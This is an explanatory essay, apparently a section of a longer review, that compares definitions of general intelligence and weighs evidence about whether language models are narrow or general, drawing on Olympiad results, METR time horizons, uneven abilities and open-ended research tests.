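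SAI avoids the objection by not claiming to be general, but it has trouble meeting the third criterion. Suppose one system learns to predict the shapes of proteins in a day and to fold laundry in a month, and another does the reverse. Which system learns faster overall depends on how much each task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues say they haven't yet defined utility. They mention economic value and agreement within society as options, and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. But the measurement depends on that choice, because without a definition of utility nobody can tell which tasks to time or how to combine the results.

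People also can't always tell in advance what will be useful. Number theory had few practical uses for centuries, but it now helps protect online payments.

Measuring speed alone also favours systems that were given a skill in advance. The preloaded card player would beat the quick learner because it needs no time to learn the game. Goldfeder and colleagues could restrict the test to tasks new to the system, but then they would need to know what it had already learned, which is the difficulty Chollet faces with priors.

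"Anything important" is therefore a vaguer range than most of those they reject. Someone applying OpenAI's definition can at least start from a list of occupations and what they pay. An advantage of SAI is that it includes tasks beyond human ability. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence was worth automating because people are bad at it, and a definition limited to what people can do would not count it.

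### The human standard

Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 definition is more concrete. They split the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten broad areas, following a theory that psychologists developed from human test scores. The areas include mathematics, reading and writing, reasoning about new problems, and long-term memory, and each of the ten counts for 10% of the total score.

This range is easy to explain, psychologists have spent a century developing tests for it, and the scores in each area show where a system is weak. The total score is less informative, because a system with full marks in nine areas and no long-term memory would score 90%, even though it couldn't remember what it had learned about a job the day before. The equal weights are also a convention, and an employer hiring a translator would choose different ones.

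Tests designed for people may measure something different in a machine, as Haznitrama and colleagues' results with matrix puzzles suggest. A human-based definition is still a reasonable way to judge whether a machine could replace a person across many kinds of mental work. It is less useful for comparing two machines with very different strengths, and of little use for assessing an animal such as an octopus.

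### Measuring generality instead

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality in AI models instead of intelligence. It reports that models' scores on the first two versions of ARC are a poor guide to their ranking on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and to their results on some practical tasks. This is a good reason not to choose an assistant by its ARC score. It's weaker evidence that ARC fails to measure intelligence, because people may prefer a reply for its tone or layout.

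Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This definition assumes neither a permanent list of important tasks nor a hidden quantity called intelligence that causes success. They illustrate it with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who trains for only handball and badminton gets a robot that fails at polo, and the one who looks for a single "athletic intelligence" can't reconcile what the three sports require. The engineer who optimises average performance over all three succeeds. The example shows that someone can pursue generality without either assumption, but it isn't evidence against a common ability, because Dhar and colleagues stipulated the outcome.

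Their definition is close to Goertzel's, and somebody still has to choose the distribution of tasks. They ask for a diverse and representative sample at the time of testing, which is practical, but a sample can only be representative of a particular range.

They also point out that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. They therefore plot success against difficulty and calculate how widely the successes are spread. They define generality as 1 divided by this spread, so a model that solves the easy tasks and fails on the hard ones counts as more general than one with scattered successes.

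This formula can give a more capable model a lower generality score. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond, and another does the same up to difficulty 10. The formula gives the first a generality of 0.31 and the second 0.11. The spread may help to compare models of similar ability, but it can't measure breadth by itself.

### Choosing between definitions

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) still hopes to find one definition for people and AI. Chen judges the candidates by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for turning everyday ideas into scientific ones, and that Wang had already applied to intelligence. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for science, and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it has nothing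 to do with what people mean by the word. A definition can depart somewhat from ordinary usage if that makes it more useful, which is why zoologists narrowed the category of fish to exclude whales.

By these standards, a definition relative to a stated range of tasks can be good. It only has to be more useful than its rivals for some scientific purpose, not the one true account of intelligence.

Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Chen prefers prediction to IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation and learning efficiency, but also requires benefit because a pedestrian who foresees exactly when a car will arrive and stays in the road hasn't behaved intelligently.

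This definition covers both choosing a chess move and forecasting the weather, but it still needs a range of tasks. A chess player and a weather forecaster each predict well in their own field, so anyone ranking them has to decide which predictions to test and what counts as a benefit.

Carnap concluded that people used "probability" for two different things, how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may be similar. Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system learns, while the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues mainly concerns what it can already do. A beginner who learns quickly would rank above an expert who learned slowly on the first definition and below that expert on the second, and both rankings could be correct.

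## Are today's AI systems narrow or general?

The best-known AI systems today are built on *language models*, networks that learn from enormous amounts of text. They are a useful test case for definitions of general intelligence because their developers didn't build them for any single task, and they do some tasks very well and others badly.

### From predicting text to doing many tasks

A language model is first trained on a very narrow task, predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the network to make the true continuation more likely. This is *self-supervised learning*, in which the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Goldfeder and colleagues credit this method with the rise of OpenAI's GPT models.

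Predicting the next word is a narrow task, but doing it well takes many skills. A network needs some French to predict the word after "The French for cheese is" and arithmetic to predict what follows "37 + 45 =". Following the plot of a detective story helps it predict the murderer's name just before the detective reveals it. Books and web pages contain a vast number of such cases, so a network that gets better at prediction also learns translation, arithmetic and much else.

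When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, people could set it a new task without changing the network. They wrote a few examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations and a fourth without one. Given a few example sums, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and got about 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about a quarter of four-digit sums.

Developers later trained models to give answers that people preferred, and to solve mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. They also connected models to tools such as web browsers and let them act, look at the result and act again.

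The old division between narrow and general AI doesn't suit today's AI systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 described narrow AI as performing "a useful and specific function". The chess computer Deep Blue is a clear example, and so is a self-driving car. A chess program couldn't find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car couldn't make a legal chess move even if its camera could see the board. A language model with a camera and a map could at least attempt both tasks.

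Language models don't behave like people. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary mental tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. She calls chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people in some ways and fall short in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find the category useful but point out that "savant" has been used to stereotype autistic people.

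Part of the confusion comes from judging how general a system is by its training goal. A narrow standard of success can produce broad abilities, as when natural selection produced people by favouring only reproduction.

### Do specialised systems win?

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to beat generalists when resources are limited. They accept the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They say that as computers improve, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, but the program will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

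Weather forecasting supports them. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which *Nature* published in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported that in the 2026 season, up to 6 September, it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' paths by up to 30% at five days. It roughly matched the official forecasts of storms' strength.

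However, the model's rivals were other forecasting models and the experts who use them. Its success shows that a specialist can be extremely good, but not that specialising more narrowly is always better. Some breadth helped this model. When Google DeepMind introduced an experimental version in 2025, it said that training the model on both global weather records and data from nearly 5,000 cyclones had greatly improved its cyclone forecasts.

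In mathematics, general systems caught up quickly. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, Google DeepMind's specialised programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) explains that AlphaGeometry combines a formal language for geometry with an engine that makes logical deductions, and that a learned model guides the search.

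A year later, Google's language model Gemini Deep Think won gold, solving five of the six problems. It worked in ordinary language and within the contest's limit of four and a half hours a session. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental language model.

These models weren't entirely general. Google said it had trained this version of Gemini further on proofs and given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions. OpenAI's researchers said their result came from general-purpose training methods instead of a method designed for the contest. Both 2024 programs included language models, so they weren't purely specialised either. The contest therefore isn't a clean comparison between a specialist and a generalist, but it does show that a system can now do very well without a special language for proofs.

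In autumn 2026, AI systems produced results far beyond the level of school competitions. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Many computer scientists had relied on this hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled how fast the work of multiplying large grids of numbers must grow with their size, which researchers had studied for decades.

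Claude models also write letters and computer programs, so they are not specialised in the way that AlphaGeometry is, although an internal version may have had extra training in mathematics. OpenAI's refutation still involved specialised software, since it came with a proof that the program Lean could check line by line. Lean can't produce mathematical ideas, but it is far more reliable than a language model at finding gaps in a proof.

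The difference between forecasting and mathematics probably depends on what a general system can learn from its ordinary training. Books and web pages contain many mathematical arguments but few of the millions of measurements of wind, pressure and temperature that a forecasting model needs. Practice at programming may also help with proofs, because both require careful steps. Specialised systems should keep their advantage where the data are unlike anything else a general system learns from.

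Belova and colleagues would go further and replace large general models with "societies" of small specialists. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out rigorous concepts. In their design, a small general model might receive a question about a new drug, send parts of it to specialists in law and biochemistry, and combine the answers. They expect this to use much less energy, which may be a good reason to build such a system. But the society as a whole would be general, and so would the model that decides which specialist to ask.

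### Uneven abilities

Researchers often call AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses a *jagged frontier*, a term from a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Harvard. According to TinyFish's (2026) summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, Gemini Deep Think, which won Olympiad gold, read clocks with hands correctly only 50.1% of the time, while people manage about 90%. On a test of ordinary computer tasks, the best model's success rate rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, close to the human figure of 72%. Newer models have since come out, so these scores are a better guide to the pattern than to current performance.

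Abilities also vary within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring *training runs*, the long computations in which a network learns, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. The tasks may also differ in length and difficulty, so skill may not explain the whole gap.

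The agents were improving quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Estimated human effort | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Employees chose which tasks to give to agents. If they held back tasks they expected agents to fail, the success rate across all research work would be lower. They may also have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the table understates the progress. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

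### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect this unevenness. They reject what they call the *linear model*, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale, with narrow AI below people, AGI about level with them and superintelligence above. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not the speed of progress. People who predict exponential growth in intelligence also need such a scale, because otherwise there is no single quantity to grow.

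One of their objections is that "human level" keeps changing. Chess once seemed a high point of human intellect but lost that status when computers mastered it. They also doubt that anyone can calculate an overall level, because two researchers could weight the same tasks in equally plausible ways and get very different numbers.

This is a strong objection to a precise scale for people and machines together, but some rankings don't depend on how tasks are weighted. If a new model is at least as good as its predecessor at every task and better at some, it ranks higher. So it can make sense to say that a series of AI models is becoming more intelligent, even if nobody can say at what point the series passes people.

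Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the linear model with a distinction between *familiar intelligence*, which resembles our own, and *strange intelligence*. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI has no such needs and works in a very different way. A system can also behave in a familiar way but produce that behaviour in a strange way, and the Turing test can detect only the familiar behaviour.

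Their main evidence comes from programs that recognise images. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it an absurd label. In a 2019 paper, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that such programs have learned nothing about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to flight, which birds, bats and insects evolved separately and which fails under different conditions for each. In the same way, people and programs recognise strawberries differently and so make mistakes on different pictures.

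They conclude that neither a bizarre mistake nor a brilliant result shows whether a system has general intelligence. If intelligence were a single quantity, one mistake that no person would make might place a system far below us. If it has many dimensions, the mistake reveals one blind spot, and nobody can tell from it how many others there are.

A random sample of a system's work is much more informative than a collection of its memorable failures. A system that answers 99.9% of questions correctly will make about 1,000 mistakes a day if a million people each ask it one question daily, and people will share the silliest ones. If a system completes 80 of 100 tasks picked at random from a stated range, its success rate over the whole range is probably between 71% and 87%.

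Rare failures can still matter a lot for safety. The ring attack on KataGo would almost never come up in ordinary play, but an opponent who knows about it can use it in every game.

Brilliant results from AI models mislead people, who assume a model has the other skills that a person with the same results would have. Someone who wins an Olympiad medal can almost certainly read a clock. Benchmark scores are correlated among AI models too, so a model that leads in mathematics will probably also beat most other models at programming. But it may lack other skills that a person equally good at mathematics would have.

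Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two work differently. This doesn't follow from their argument. A difference in design explains why machines and people have different weak points, but a machine could outperform people even at the tasks it does worst.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, summarises progress with the *time horizon*, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is one half.

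Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks that take people half an hour, 50% of those that take four hours and 10% of those that take 32 hours. Its 50% time horizon is four hours. On the same curve, its 80% time horizon is only about 65 minutes, so someone who needs reliable work should expect it to handle only much shorter tasks. The agent itself wouldn't usually work for four hours on a four-hour task, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

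Tasks that take people about the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

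The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if those times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of ten hours could then be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

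This progress also counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that language models are brittle on long tasks because they produce one token at a time, which lets errors build up. LeCun has expressed this as a formula: if each token has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are right is (1 − e)^n. At one error per 1,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer would be error-free about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula gives the chance of success only if any error ruins the answer for good. An agent that runs its program, sees it crash and repairs it can make many errors and still finish the task.

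Time horizons are weak evidence about breadth, however, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a model had a 27-hour horizon at programming, a horizon two orders of magnitude shorter would be about 16 minutes.

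### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) think the most important division is between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on the two kinds of task.

A good reason to expect a gap is that reinforcement learning needs a reward. A computer can quickly check whether a program passes its tests, but it can't easily judge whether a new line of research is promising, and the researchers themselves may not know for years.

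*Shadow evaluations* are one way to test AI agents on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents the central question of a good unpublished paper, then asked that paper's authors to grade the results. The agents worked on two such papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors firmly rejected both results.

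Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already found their own answers, which may have made them harder to please. Giving human researchers the same questions and the same six days would be a useful comparison. The result is still informative because it separates two abilities that usually go together in people, doing all the engineering for a paper and having some idea of what to investigate.

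The tests came from CRUX, a project that sets AI agents long tasks in the real world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the project's first task was to develop and publish a mobile app. CRUX records every human intervention and releases the logs, because a little unreported help could make an agent seem much more capable than it is.

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", so AI is improving at open-ended work too. Matt Putz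 of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so it is difficult to say whether the gap is growing.

A task can be checkable and still require great originality. Nobody could have told a computer how to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but a computer could check the refutation once it existed. Current systems seem to lack skill at work where feedback is slow, expensive or a matter of opinion. Such work is a large part of what people do, including most management, teaching and politics.

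### Culture without a body

Language models challenge the situated view because they make it hard to argue that broad intelligence requires a body like ours. They have no hands, hunger or childhood, but they can do a wider range of mental work than any animal except humans.

Language models learn from human culture, the store of knowledge that Chollet emphasised. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without any human games, but nobody has built a system as broad as a language model without a huge amount of human writing.

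Culture isn't enough without a learner able to use it, though, as Viki the chimpanzee's upbringing showed. Older programs that only counted which words tend to follow each other could process the same books as a modern network and still not write a sensible page.

A model's surroundings also affect what it can do. METR gives each model a *scaffold*, software that supplies tools and manages its work, and tries to choose a suitable one. METR also warns that its tasks need much less background knowledge than most real jobs. An eight-hour time horizon means what a new employee or a contractor could do in eight hours, and someone who knew the project well might need far less time. The situated view is right that ability depends on context, for people as well as machines, but METR can still compare agents by giving them similar tasks and stating the conditions.

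Learning from human culture doesn't limit a system to what people already know, because no book contained a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In mathematics, a model can go beyond its training data by trying ideas and checking the results. A model depends on people for feedback as well as text when only they can judge whether an idea is good.
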